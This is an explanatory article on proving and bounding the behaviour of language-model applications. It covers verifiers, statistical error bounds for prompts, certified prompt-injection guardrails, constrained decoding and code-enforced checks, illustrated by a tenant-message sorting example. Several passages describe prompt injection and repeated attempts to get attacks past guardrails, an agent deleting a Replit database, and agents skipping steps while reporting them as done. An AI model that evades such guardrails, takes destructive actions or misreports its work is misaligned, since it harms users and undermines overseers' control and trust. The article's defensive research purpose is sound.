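Researchers have spent years developing verifiers that prove properties of neural networks. The property they study most is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given input.

The usual method calculates limits on the numbers inside the network, layer by layer. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The total is always twice the first input, so it also lies between −2 and 2, but a simple method that treats the sum and difference as unrelated gives limits of −4 and 4.

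These limits are sound, meaning the true value never falls outside them, but they are loose. If the specification required a total below 3, the network would meet it, but the simple method could not prove it. Better methods track how the numbers depend on each other. Methods that always reach a definite answer, given enough time, also divide the problem into smaller cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. For networks built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, verifying robustness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

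Memory is another limit. The weights alone of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs take up about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found ways to split this load across two graphics processors, but they still verified only image classifiers and other fairly simple networks.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the field as still at "a very early stage". They tested ten models, with one to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. For a given review, they proved that the label stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the numbers that represent one word. On the six-layer models, their method proved this for changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best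 method could.

A proof like this covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's numbers are close enough to the original word's. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, only that it stays the same. On one of the two datasets, the models were right about 81% to 83% of the time.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives a method for calculating a limit on how far the output of one attention head can move when its input tokens change slightly. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the limits were tighter than those from standard methods for every head, typically by a factor of four to 20. The paper also proves that finding the exact worst case for a head is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query (the numbers compared with each token to set its weight) can vary along with the tokens. If the query is fixed, the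 exact worst case is easy to calculate.

Each of these certificates applies to one head, and a limit for one head doesn't determine which words the model will generate. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend certificates across several layers, again for models about the size of GPT-2 or smaller.

### What verifiers can prove about generated text

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, works with much larger models because it doesn't analyze the network's internal calculations. It takes one fixed prompt and explores the possible answers. At each step, it selects the most probable answer it hasn't dealt with yet. If that answer is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token; otherwise, the checking program accepts or rejects it.

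The probability of an acceptable answer must be at least the total probability of the accepted answers and at most one minus the total probability of the rejected ones. Suppose BEAVER is run on the tenant prompt with the polite message about gas, and only URGENT is acceptable. It might find that {"label": "URGENT"} has a probability of 0.90 and {"label": "ROUTINE"} has 0.06. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.90 and 0.94, and the gap of 0.04 is the total probability of the answers BEAVER hasn't explored. The bounds are correct no matter when the software stops. If answers have a maximum length, it could in principle explore all of them and find the exact probability.

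Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. In one task, the models completed a piece of code by adding up to 32 tokens, and the checking program looked for known security flaws. Each model received 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with a system prompt designed to bring out bad behavior. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER could classify by the probability of acceptable code.

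| Model | Proved to be at least 90% | Proved to be below 90% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 103 | 143 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59 | 117 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 120 | 161 |
| Qwen3 30B | 57 | 97 | 146 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 155 | 120 |

These proofs cover models of a practical size, which is a real advance. But the method left between 40% and 54% of the prompts undecided, and a prompt in the first column could still produce flawed code in up to one run in ten. Each prompt took about two minutes to check. The results apply only to sampling at a temperature of 1, and the method requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

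Longer answers are a bigger obstacle because the number of possible answers grows so quickly with length. For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled some chains of reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer after each one. Even among chains where the drafted code was acceptable, the final answer's proven probability of being acceptable was below 90% for 22% of chains with one model and 49% with the other.

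The tenant prompt would suit BEAVER well because the answers are only a few tokens long. With an open model, the manager could probably get tight bounds for the message about gas. Those bounds would cover only that exact message, so BEAVER would have to start again from bounds of 0 and 1 for the next tenant's message.

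## Statistical bounds on how often a prompted model errs

BEAVER's bounds cover one message at a time. A test on a sample of messages can give bounds that also cover messages tenants haven't sent yet. These bounds come from the test, so they don't contradict the argument that a prompt comes without a guarantee. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, nevertheless claim that improving the system prompt is enough to give a general-purpose model "statistically guaranteed risk control".

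### A bound from 300 urgent messages

The worst mistake the sorting software can make is to miss an emergency. To find out how often this happens, the property manager picks 300 past urgent messages at random, leaving out any used to write the prompt. The model labels all 300 URGENT.

The true miss rate may still be above zero. If the model misses a share *q* of all urgent messages, and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in 300 is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. For *q* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so a clean test would be quite lucky. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean test has a chance of exactly 5%:

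$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

That is about 1.0%. If the model misses some of the messages, the manager can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For *k* misses in *m* cases, it is the value of *q* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} q^i (1-q)^{m-i} = \beta$$

where *β* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, here 0.05. One miss in 300 gives a bound of about 1.6%, and three misses give 2.6%.

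The 95% means that if many people tested prompts this way, no more than about one in 20 would get a bound below the true error rate.

The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 messages came from 30 burst pipes, with ten neighbors reporting each one in similar words, the manager would have closer to 30 independent cases. A test of 30 cases with no errors only bounds the error rate at 9.5%.

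Collecting the cases also takes a lot of reading. If one message in ten is urgent, the manager has to read about 3,000 messages to find 300 urgent ones. Bounding the miss rate at 0.1% would take about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, so the manager would have to read about 30,000 messages.

A prompt that made the model label every message URGENT would pass this test. The manager therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of routine messages the model labels correctly, to choose among the prompts that pass.

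### Choosing among several prompts

Suppose the manager tests 20 prompts on the same 300 messages and keeps one that had no misses. If every prompt has a true miss rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of having no misses in the test. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt has none is about 63%. The manager would then report an upper bound just under 1% for a prompt whose true miss rate is above it.

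The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of error by the number of prompts. Each of the 20 bounds may now be wrong with a probability of only 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.05. This holds even if the prompts tend to miss the same messages. The bound for a prompt with a clean test becomes

$$1 - 0.0025^{1/300} \approx 0.0198$$

or about 2.0%. Getting it back to 1% would take nearly 600 urgent messages without a miss. After that, extra prompts cost little: with 1,000 candidates, 300 clean cases would still give a bound of 3.2%. But the manager has to settle on all the candidates before seeing any results.

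### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general procedure in *Prompt Risk Control*. Their example is an organization that wants a helpful chatbot but worries about toxic replies.

1. The organization writes the candidate prompts. Five instructions combined with five worked examples give 25 candidates.
2. It chooses a loss, which is a score for a single reply, usually between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Here, another model scores each reply for toxicity.
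3. It chooses a risk, which summarizes the losses across all users. The average is the simplest choice, but this organization uses the toxicity score that 92.5% of replies stay below.
4. It sets the highest acceptable risk, *α*, and the accepted chance of error, *δ*. Both are 0.05 here, so the confidence level is 95%.
5. It runs every candidate on a sample of user queries and calculates an upper bound on each one's risk, corrected for the number of candidates.
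6. It keeps the prompts with a bound below *α* and deploys the most helpful of them.

If *P̂* is the set of prompts that pass and *R*(*p*) is the true risk of prompt *p*, the procedure ensures that

$$\Pr\big(R(p) \le \alpha \text{ for every } p \in \hat{P}\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The set may be empty, in which case the organization needs better prompts or a better model.

Zollo and colleagues tried a similar setup with 20 prompts, 3,500 queries and Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. The prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit on new queries, while the one their procedure chose stayed within it. The first included the instruction to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", and the second included instructions to show positivity, knowledge and kindness. It would have been hard to guess from the wording which prompt would stay within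 the limit.

The choice of formula also greatly affects the bound. Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, but for the manager's 300 clean cases it would give a bound of 7.1% instead of 1.0%. In a test on programming problems, Zollo and colleagues also got tighter bounds from a more specialized formula than from Hoeffding's.

### Improving a prompt on its own test set

Most people test a prompt, read the messages it got wrong, add a sentence about them and test again. After a few rounds, the prompt may pass all 300 cases, but the bound of 1.0% no longer applies, because the formula assumes that the prompt didn't depend on the test messages. In the extreme case, the manager could paste all 300 messages into the prompt with their labels, and the model would probably get every one right, but that result wouldn't be evidence of how well it handles new messages.

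An agent's score can rise much more on the tasks used to select its prompt than on new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer in which a language model reviews a prompt's results and then rewrites the prompt. The agent's score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used to select the prompt. On 500 new tasks, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain less than half as large.

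A larger selection set reduces the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that the prompts GEPA chose for Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, scored 12.7 points higher on the selection items than on new ones when there were 64 selection items, and 5.2 points higher when there were 256. Small sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right but were more than eight points apart on 120 new ones.

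Using fresh messages for the final score avoids the problem, but labeled messages are expensive, so people want to reuse them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that this is possible if a procedure limits what each test's results reveal.

The tenant prompt example shows why such limits help. Suppose the manager tests five prompts in a row, and each rewrite depends only on the results so far. If the manager sees only "pass" or "fail", there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of results, and so at most 32 possible sixth prompts. A Bonferroni correction can cover them all, including the ones the manager never writes. If the manager saw more detailed results, there would be more possible prompts to cover.

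| What the manager sees after each test | Possible sixth prompts | Bound if the sixth prompt has no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 32 | 2.1% |
| The number of misses | About 2.5 trillion | 10.0% |
| Which messages the model missed | 2¹⁵⁰⁰ | 96.9% |

The most natural way to improve a prompt is to read its failures, but doing this with failures from the test set makes the error bound computed on that set almost useless. The manager should therefore read failures only from a separate training set.

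### Certifying guardrail prompts

Jawad and colleagues applied both approaches to guardrails, which are filters that check an AI system's inputs or outputs. Their guardrail is an ordinary language model instructed in its system prompt to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. It is mainly meant to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override a model's instructions, for instance with a command hidden in an email.

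The share of attacks that the guardrail misses must stay below a target *α*. Among the prompts that meet this target, the goal is to find the one that lets through the most harmless text. The experiments used 20% of each dataset to write prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test, and allowed a 10% chance of error.

#### A fixed pool of prompts

Their first method, CPS, runs GEPA on 20 random samples of the training data to produce 20 prompts. It then calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound for each prompt on the certification data, dividing the allowed chance of a wrong bound by 20. Of the prompts with a bound no higher than *α*, it picks the one that allows the largest share of harmless text. If none qualifies, it returns no prompt.

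The correction makes small datasets hard to use. Deepset, a collection of direct attacks and ordinary requests, had only 149 attacks for certification. A prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%, and still meet a target of 10%. BIPIA, which contains texts with hidden instructions, had 903 attacks, so a prompt could miss up to about 7.4%.

#### Rewriting with limited feedback

The second method, CRISP, keeps improving its prompts during certification. It starts with one prompt and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, a language model can rewrite the prompts. It changes certified prompts to allow more harmless text and uncertified prompts to catch more attacks. The rewriting model receives a few mistakes from the training data, but no examples from the certification data.

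Each new prompt goes through Guess-and-Check, a method from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), which CRISP adapts as follows:

- The software calculates a bound on missed attacks from the training data. This is the guess. If it is above *α*, the software rejects the prompt without using the certification data.
- Otherwise, it calculates a second bound from the attacks in the certification data. If the guess is higher than this bound, the software releases the guess. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
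- If the check fails, the software releases a rounded estimate with a safety margin. This reveals more, so later bounds have to be stricter.

The search ends early if the software can no longer release a valid estimate. The proof uses the same reasoning as the calculation for the sixth tenant prompt. Once the training data and the random choices made during rewriting are fixed, each possible series of check results determines the next prompt. CRISP assigns each series a share of the 10% error chance, and the shares total at most 10%.

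#### Results

The table shows results on BIPIA's test data with gpt-5.4-mini as the guardrail. GEPA and ProTeGi optimize for average accuracy and set no limit on missed attacks.

| Method | Target for missed attacks | Attacks missed (%) | Harmless texts allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | None | 38 | 93 |
| GEPA | None | 40 | 95 |
| ProTeGi | None | 15 | 78 |
| CPS | 10% or 20% | No prompt certified | No prompt certified |
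| CPS | 30% | 17 | 86 |
| CRISP | 10% | 1 | 78 |
| CRISP | 20% | 14 | 85 |
| CRISP | 30% | 18 | 89 |

Across two models, two datasets and three targets, CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of the 12 cases, while CRISP found one in every case. Every certified prompt met its target on the test data. But CRISP can be very cautious. In the table, with a target of 10%, it missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 22% of harmless texts.

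Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random selections from BIPIA. Every certified prompt met its target, 49 of 49 at 20% and 50 of 50 at 30%. This is good evidence that the method works, but it is weaker than evidence from 50 separate datasets because the selections came from the same pool and overlapped.

These targets are also loose. Sorting software that could miss one emergency in ten would be no use to the property manager.

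### Accepting only some of the answers

Another way to get a bound is to keep the prompt and accept only the model's more reliable answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) present one such method, Conformal Labeling, in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*. It needs a calibration set of examples with known labels and a score for how uncertain the model is about each answer, such as one minus the probability of the chosen label.

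The method compares each new answer with the calibration answers that the model got wrong. If there are *n*₀ of these, the new answer's *p*-value is roughly

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of wrong answers with lower uncertainty}}{1 + n_0}$$

A small *p*-value means that the model was seldom this certain when it was wrong.

Suppose the model mislabels about 20% of 1,000 calibration messages. The manager can then expect about 100 wrong labels among 500 new messages. About 40% of those wrong labels should have a *p*-value of 0.4 or less, so accepting every label up to that threshold would include about 40 mistakes. If 400 labels are accepted, their estimated error rate is about 10%. The software chooses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate within the target, and a person handles the remaining messages.

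Huang and colleagues tested this with three differently worded prompts, using Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The target was 10%.

| Prompt | Error rate before selection (%) | Error rate among accepted answers (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.46 | 9.97 | 82.99 |
| 2 | 21.48 | 9.94 | 82.58 |
| 3 | 22.10 | 10.00 | 79.18 |

All three prompts had an error rate near 22% before selection and the target rate after it. The third was slightly worse, so the software accepted fewer of its correct answers. The prompts only asked for the letter of the correct option, so the bound came from the calibration data and the selection rule.

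This bound is weaker than those from CPS and CRISP because it applies to the average over many runs. In another test with the same model and benchmark, the error rate went over the 10% target in 48% of runs, even with 1,000 calibration examples. Nine runs in ten stayed below about 11.4%, compared with 13.9% when there were 100 calibration examples.

Conformal Labeling doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The manager could instead run each message several times and use the share of answers that disagree with the most common one as the uncertainty score. For one model on difficult mathematics problems, with a target of 2.5%, this score raised the share of correct answers accepted to 95%, from 27% with a score based on token probabilities.

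### What the bound leaves open

A bound of 1% applies to urgent messages as a group. Zollo and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't extend to each individual. In a test by Huang and colleagues, the overall error rate met the target, but the rate for questions about machine learning exceeded it. They fixed this by calibrating each subject separately, which requires enough labeled examples from each.

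The bound also assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. A sample from the summer would contain few messages about frozen pipes, so its error rate would be a poor guide to the error rate in January. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimized prompt can do well on new data from the same source but worse on related tasks, often because it has accumulated narrow instructions.

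If the manager takes over a second building, an extension of Prompt Risk Control might help. It uses unlabeled messages from the new building to select a similar mix of labeled messages from the old one, and widens the bound to allow for errors in the matching. It requires that a message have the same correct label in both buildings. When Zollo and colleagues moved from ordinary chatbot queries to deliberately harmful ones, the median toxicity score was 0.00083. The original bound of 0.00078 was slightly too low. The adjusted bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median.

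Attackers are harder to allow for because they don't send random messages. If a guardrail misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Jawad and colleagues tested up to 100 versions of each of 30 attacks. About 80% of the attacks eventually succeeded against prompts from GEPA, compared with no more than 7% for CRISP with a 10% target. But 7% of 30 is about two attacks, so the 95% upper bound is about 20%. In the main test with the same guardrail model, CRISP's prompt for that target also blocked 42% of harmless texts, which probably made it harder to get anything through. The researchers say their certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

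The bound doesn't apply to a changed model either. The manager can rerun the same 300 messages after an update, but if the manager then rewrites the prompt in response to the failures, those messages are no longer a fresh test of the new prompt.

Finally, the bound depends on the labels being correct. Suppose the manager, like the model, had labeled the polite message about gas as routine. It would be missing from the 300 urgent cases, and the test wouldn't count the model's ROUTINE as a miss. If the manager overlooked 2% of all urgent messages in this way and the model would miss them too, a reported bound of 1% should be about 3%. A larger test set with the same labeling mistakes wouldn't fix this, but a second person who labels the messages independently might catch some of the mistakes.

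## Checks and constraints outside the model

The property manager can write a few lines of code that forward the model's output only if it is one of the two labels. Nobody can prove that the model will always return one of them, but people can prove things about the code because its rules are exact. Firm guarantees in applications built on language models usually come from ordinary software, which either restricts the tokens the decoder can choose or checks an output before anything acts on it.

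### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding starts from a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. The manager's schema requires a JSON object with one field, "label", whose value is URGENT or ROUTINE. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next at each point in the text. It then repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
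2. The software marks the tokens that the grammar permits after the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and the decoder picks from them.

If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for a token *v*, the new probability is

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

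Suppose that, for the message about the boiler and the newborn, the model gives "This" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and the opening brace 0.4. The grammar requires a valid answer to start with the brace, so the brace's probability becomes 1. The grammar also forces the field name, so the model's probabilities don't affect the output until the label.

| Next word | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
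|---|---|---|---|
| URGENT | 0.50 | Yes | 0.71 |
| ROUTINE | 0.20 | Yes | 0.29 |
| HIGH | 0.20 | No | 0 |
| Urgent | 0.10 | No | 0 |

A real model may split a label into several tokens, so the software applies a mask at each token in turn. Masking takes little extra time. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), the popular tool XGrammar computes many of its masks in advance and adds almost no delay in some settings.

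### What the mask guarantees

If the grammar is correct, every finished output is valid, whatever message a tenant sends. This formal guarantee doesn't depend on the prompt or the model's weights, so it would hold even for a model that produced random text.

The output must still finish to satisfy its schema. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the limit on output length from 512 to 4,096 tokens, but with existing methods the share of outputs that satisfied their schema hardly changed and stayed well below 100%. A decoder can keep opening nested lists, which the grammar always permits, and never close them. The paper's own method measures how far the text is from a complete answer and guides the decoder towards one.

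The tenant schema has no nested lists, but JSON allows any number of spaces between symbols, and a grammar that does the same could let the model produce spaces until it reaches its length limit. If the grammar fixes the spacing, the model can produce only two outputs, both short enough to finish.

The mask does not make the label correct. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark with three possible verdicts, says that a model that always returns a valid verdict has an accuracy floor of 33%. Random guessing would score 33% if the verdicts were equally common, but a consistently wrong model can score lower.

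Masking can also hide a problem. If a model receives a message in a language it handles badly, it might return a confused sentence, which the forwarding program would report as an error. The mask forces the model to return a valid label instead, so the program detects no error. The manager could add a third label, UNSURE, and send messages with that label to a person, though the model may not always use it when it should.

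### How much of a schema the tools enforce

Real schemas can be much more complicated than the manager's, and tools often support only part of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A tool has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error. It has empirical coverage if its outputs in a test comply with the schema. It has true coverage if its constraints permit exactly the texts that the schema permits. A guarantee requires at least that the tool never permits an invalid text, which is hard to establish by testing because a schema can apply to infinitely many texts.

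*Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested popular tools on 9,558 real schemas and found coverage as low as 50%. A simpler method reached 95% by letting the model write freely, checking the finished text with an ordinary validator, and sending any errors back for another attempt. This typically took an extra one to three seconds per schema. Validation is easier than masking because a validator only checks a complete text, whereas a mask has to determine, after every token, which next tokens could still lead to a valid text.

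Some gaps in coverage are easy to notice. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar could not compile 53 of 851 schemas because they used unsupported features, such as a rule that all items in a list must be different. A tool that accepts a schema but enforces it incorrectly is more dangerous. *DConstrain* (2026) tested XGrammar on 305 schemas that its own tool had rejected, and XGrammar accepted 298. For 123 of the schemas, one version of XGrammar let through complete JSON texts that broke the rules.

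One of these schemas required a value to match exactly one of five types, including "integer" and "number". The value 5 matches both, so it is invalid, but a grammar that allows any of the five types would accept it. The 305 schemas were difficult, so these results don't show how often XGrammar fails in general.

The opposite mistake is to exclude a token that could have led to a valid answer. The company .txt, which has its own constrained-decoding engine, points out that these false rejections produce no visible error. The output is still valid, but the software may have ruled out the best answer.

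Some products with a "structured output" option may not use a mask at all. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that vendors differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. According to *ClaimDB*, some agent frameworks only add an instruction to the prompt, and the model may not follow it. The manager can avoid most of these doubts by running a validator on every finished output, even when a mask is used.

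### Whether enforced formats make answers worse

A mask can change the label as well as the layout. Suppose the model gives "UR" a probability of 0.6 and "ROUTINE" 0.4 at the start of the label, but would continue "UR" as the invalid label "URGENCY LOW" 90% of the time and as "URGENT" 10% of the time. Without a mask, URGENT has a total probability of 0.06 and ROUTINE 0.4, so 87% of the valid answers would be ROUTINE. With the mask, the decoder still picks "UR" 60% of the time, but can then continue only with "GENT". The final label is therefore URGENT in 60% of cases, although without the mask the model would usually have written "URGENCY LOW" or "ROUTINE".

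Naming the labels in the prompt should make such cases rare, because it takes probability away from "URGENCY LOW" before the software masks anything.

Researchers disagree about how much enforced formats reduce accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of answers that fit the schema but are wrong, especially from models with fewer than 3 billion weights. A small model may need to write out its working, and a rigid schema leaves little room for that. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), imposing the format too early cut the reasoning short and worsened results by more than 30% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but had minimal effect on classification.

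*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that models were much better at producing JSON for a given schema when a grammar enforced that schema. A general JSON grammar helped less, and models did worst with no grammar. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models and concluded that the apparent losses from constrained decoding came largely from unfair comparisons, because the constrained and unconstrained versions used different prompts and output formats. They also found that ruling out invalid answers made results more reliable.

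*The Format Tax* (2026) helps to reconcile these findings. It compared ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. For most combinations of open model, task and format, structured output was less accurate than free text, whether or not the software used a mask. This suggests much of the loss comes from asking for the format, which fits what Nguyen and colleagues found. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting a model reason freely before producing the structured answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

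*STAGE* reports that adding XGrammar to a model the researchers had trained to produce JSON lowered the share of valid outputs by four percentage points. The researchers suggest that the grammar removed tokens the model would have used correctly. But the schemas that XGrammar couldn't compile make up 6% of the test set, so they alone could explain the drop if the researchers counted them as failures.

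Sorting tenants' messages takes little reasoning, so a mask will probably do little harm. If the manager wants some reasoning anyway, the schema can have a "reason" field before the "label" field. The model generates the fields in order, so a reason that comes after the label can't influence it.

### Three levels of assurance

A mask can't enforce the rule that the manager's agent must get approval before booking a repair. A booking request can be valid JSON and still lack approval. The rule depends on facts outside the text, so another part of the program has to check it.

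Weng and colleagues sort constraints into three levels by how strongly a program enforces them. The table applies the levels to the approval rule.

| Level | In the manager's software | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The system prompt tells the agent to get approval | The model generates a booking anyway |
| Code-checked | The program looks for a recorded approval before it sends a booking | The check has a bug |
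| Capability-bound | The agent can only draft bookings, and sending one requires the manager's password | It can't, according to Weng and colleagues |

The last entry is true only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. An agent that can't use the booking system but can send email could still write to a plumber.

Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites, which are places in a program's code where it sends a request to a model and uses the reply. At these sites, 48% of the outputs affected what the program did next or ran as code, and nearly three-quarters of those outputs never reached a person.

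Code could have checked 268 of the prompt constraints that programs only requested, which made up 67% of the total. For example, one stock-trading agent asks a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the program checks only that the reply contains a request to use a tool.

#### Checks that miss the point

At 82% of the call sites, code checked something both before and after the call. Weng and colleagues compared these checks with an expected contract, which is the full set of constraints needed for the call site to work safely. Only 26 of 492 call sites (5.3%) met their whole contract, and the typical call site met a third of its contract.

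The research assistant STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval. An optional safety feature in Google's Gemini CLI asks a model whether an action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action, which engineers call failing open. A check on the manager's bookings should fail closed, so that a missing or unreadable approval blocks the booking.

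The 5.3% figure depends on judgments about what each call site needs, and language models did much of the analysis. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote each expected contract from a description of the task, without access to the code, and another extracted the actual constraints from the code. Three of the researchers then reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments with high agreement. But they were mostly reviewing answers a model had already written, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints.

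Gaps in a contract are often harmless. Weng and colleagues found 1,697 gaps and ruled out 83% of them as security threats, for instance because another check would stop the bad output. In the remaining gaps, they found 60 weaknesses that someone might exploit or a model's own mistake might trigger. They triggered 38 of these, nearly all with a real model.

Small changes to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed 23 of the weaknesses completely. Labeling untrusted text in the prompt had mixed results in the three cases where it was tried. Of the 22 weaknesses that never triggered, 15 were safe only because the model or the service that ran it refused to produce the harmful output, and a different model might not refuse.

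### Guidance and enforcement

Baracaldo blames the deleted Replit database on "Pretty Please" enforcement. She considers putting rules in a prompt a good way to guide an agent towards a suitable plan, but she objects to treating that guidance as enforcement when software could enforce the rules.

In her framework, Baracaldo asks how exact the rule is, how firmly the chosen method enforces it, and where in the application the enforcement happens, such as inside the model or at the point where the agent calls a tool. A ban on a list of words is exact, and a program can apply it the same way every time. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague, so the best available check may be another model that sometimes makes mistakes. Baracaldo accepts such mistakes for vague rules. She would also use a model-based filter alongside the word list, since each may catch things the other misses.

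She warns against relying on a prompt alone to enforce an exact rule. "Never share another tenant's phone number" is an exact rule if the manager has a list of the numbers, because software can compare every outgoing message with the list. Software can't check "Never embarrass a tenant" this way, so a prompt plus a second model may be the best the manager can do.

Baracaldo also advises against having a model guard itself, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. In her paper, she argues for her approach on design grounds and doesn't measure how many incidents it would prevent. The results from Weng and colleagues support part of her argument, since changes to the code stopped attacks that the prompts had not.

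### Turning written rules into checks

Prompts are appealing partly because writing a check for every rule by hand takes time. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to write the checks. It reads a software project's rule file, AGENTS.md, and turns each rule it can into a small program. For example, the instruction "NEVER use `npm run compile`" becomes a wrapper that intercepts the command, blocks it and displays the rule. Other programs look for forbidden patterns in the code or check which parts of a project depend on which. For rules that need judgment, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

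Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks. In all three versions of the test, the agent had the project's instructions in its prompt.

| Added to the instructions | Final code with no detected violation (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Feedback from a critic model | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| ContextCov | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The middle column favors ContextCov because its own checks did the scoring, and only its agent had received feedback from them. The 50.3% may also be a mistake. The paper gives the same figures (151 clean results out of 300, with an average of 1.01 violations) for the critic model's own assessment of that code, so the 50.3% may not come from ContextCov's checks.

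The number of tasks solved is better evidence because it comes from separate tests. ContextCov's agent solved 13 more tasks than the agent with instructions alone, a difference that would be fairly unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.031). So the extra rules don't seem to have hindered the agent overall, although on one project the number solved fell from three out of six to zero.

People examined 384 of the violations ContextCov had reported in existing code and found that about 83% were real. Some of the false alarms occur because ContextCov is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, if a rule says "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing packages), ContextCov blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the author had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that this is better than missing a violation because a developer can correct a false alarm.

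#### Checking that a step really happened

An agent can also skip a step and report it as done. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides a long job into stages and puts a check between them. The agent gets only the instructions and tools for the current stage. When it finishes, a separate program looks for evidence such as saved files and ignores the agent's account of its progress. If items are missing, the agent receives a list of them and tries again. After a set number of failures, the job stops.

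A rule can become one of these checks, or gates, only if the answer to four questions is yes:

- Can a program decide whether the rule was followed?
- Does following it leave evidence?
- Does it matter at the boundary between two stages?
- Could the sentence be deleted from the prompt without losing anything else?

The instruction "Save a photo of the finished repair before closing the job" would pass. "Consider whether the tenant is vulnerable" fails the second question because thinking about something leaves no reliable evidence, so that instruction stays in the prompt.

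Huang and colleagues claim to prove that compliance with such gates doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. If each of *m* checks has a probability *δ* of going wrong, compliance is

$$(1-\delta)^m$$

which is 1 when the checks are perfect. With 20 checks and an error rate of 1%, it falls to about 0.82. The formula also leaves out the case in which the agent runs out of attempts. A perfect gate can guarantee that the agent never moves on without the required evidence, but it can't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. The evidence can be misleading too, since an agent could save a photo of the wrong boiler.

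In the experiment, agents had to find a hidden security flaw in a piece of software. With one long prompt, the agent examined six files and missed the flaw. A version with some gates produced 25,232 readable source files but analyzed only 19, and also missed the flaw. With StateGate, the agent produced and analyzed 178 files and found the flaw. This is encouraging, but the experiment covers a single task and reports one result per method.

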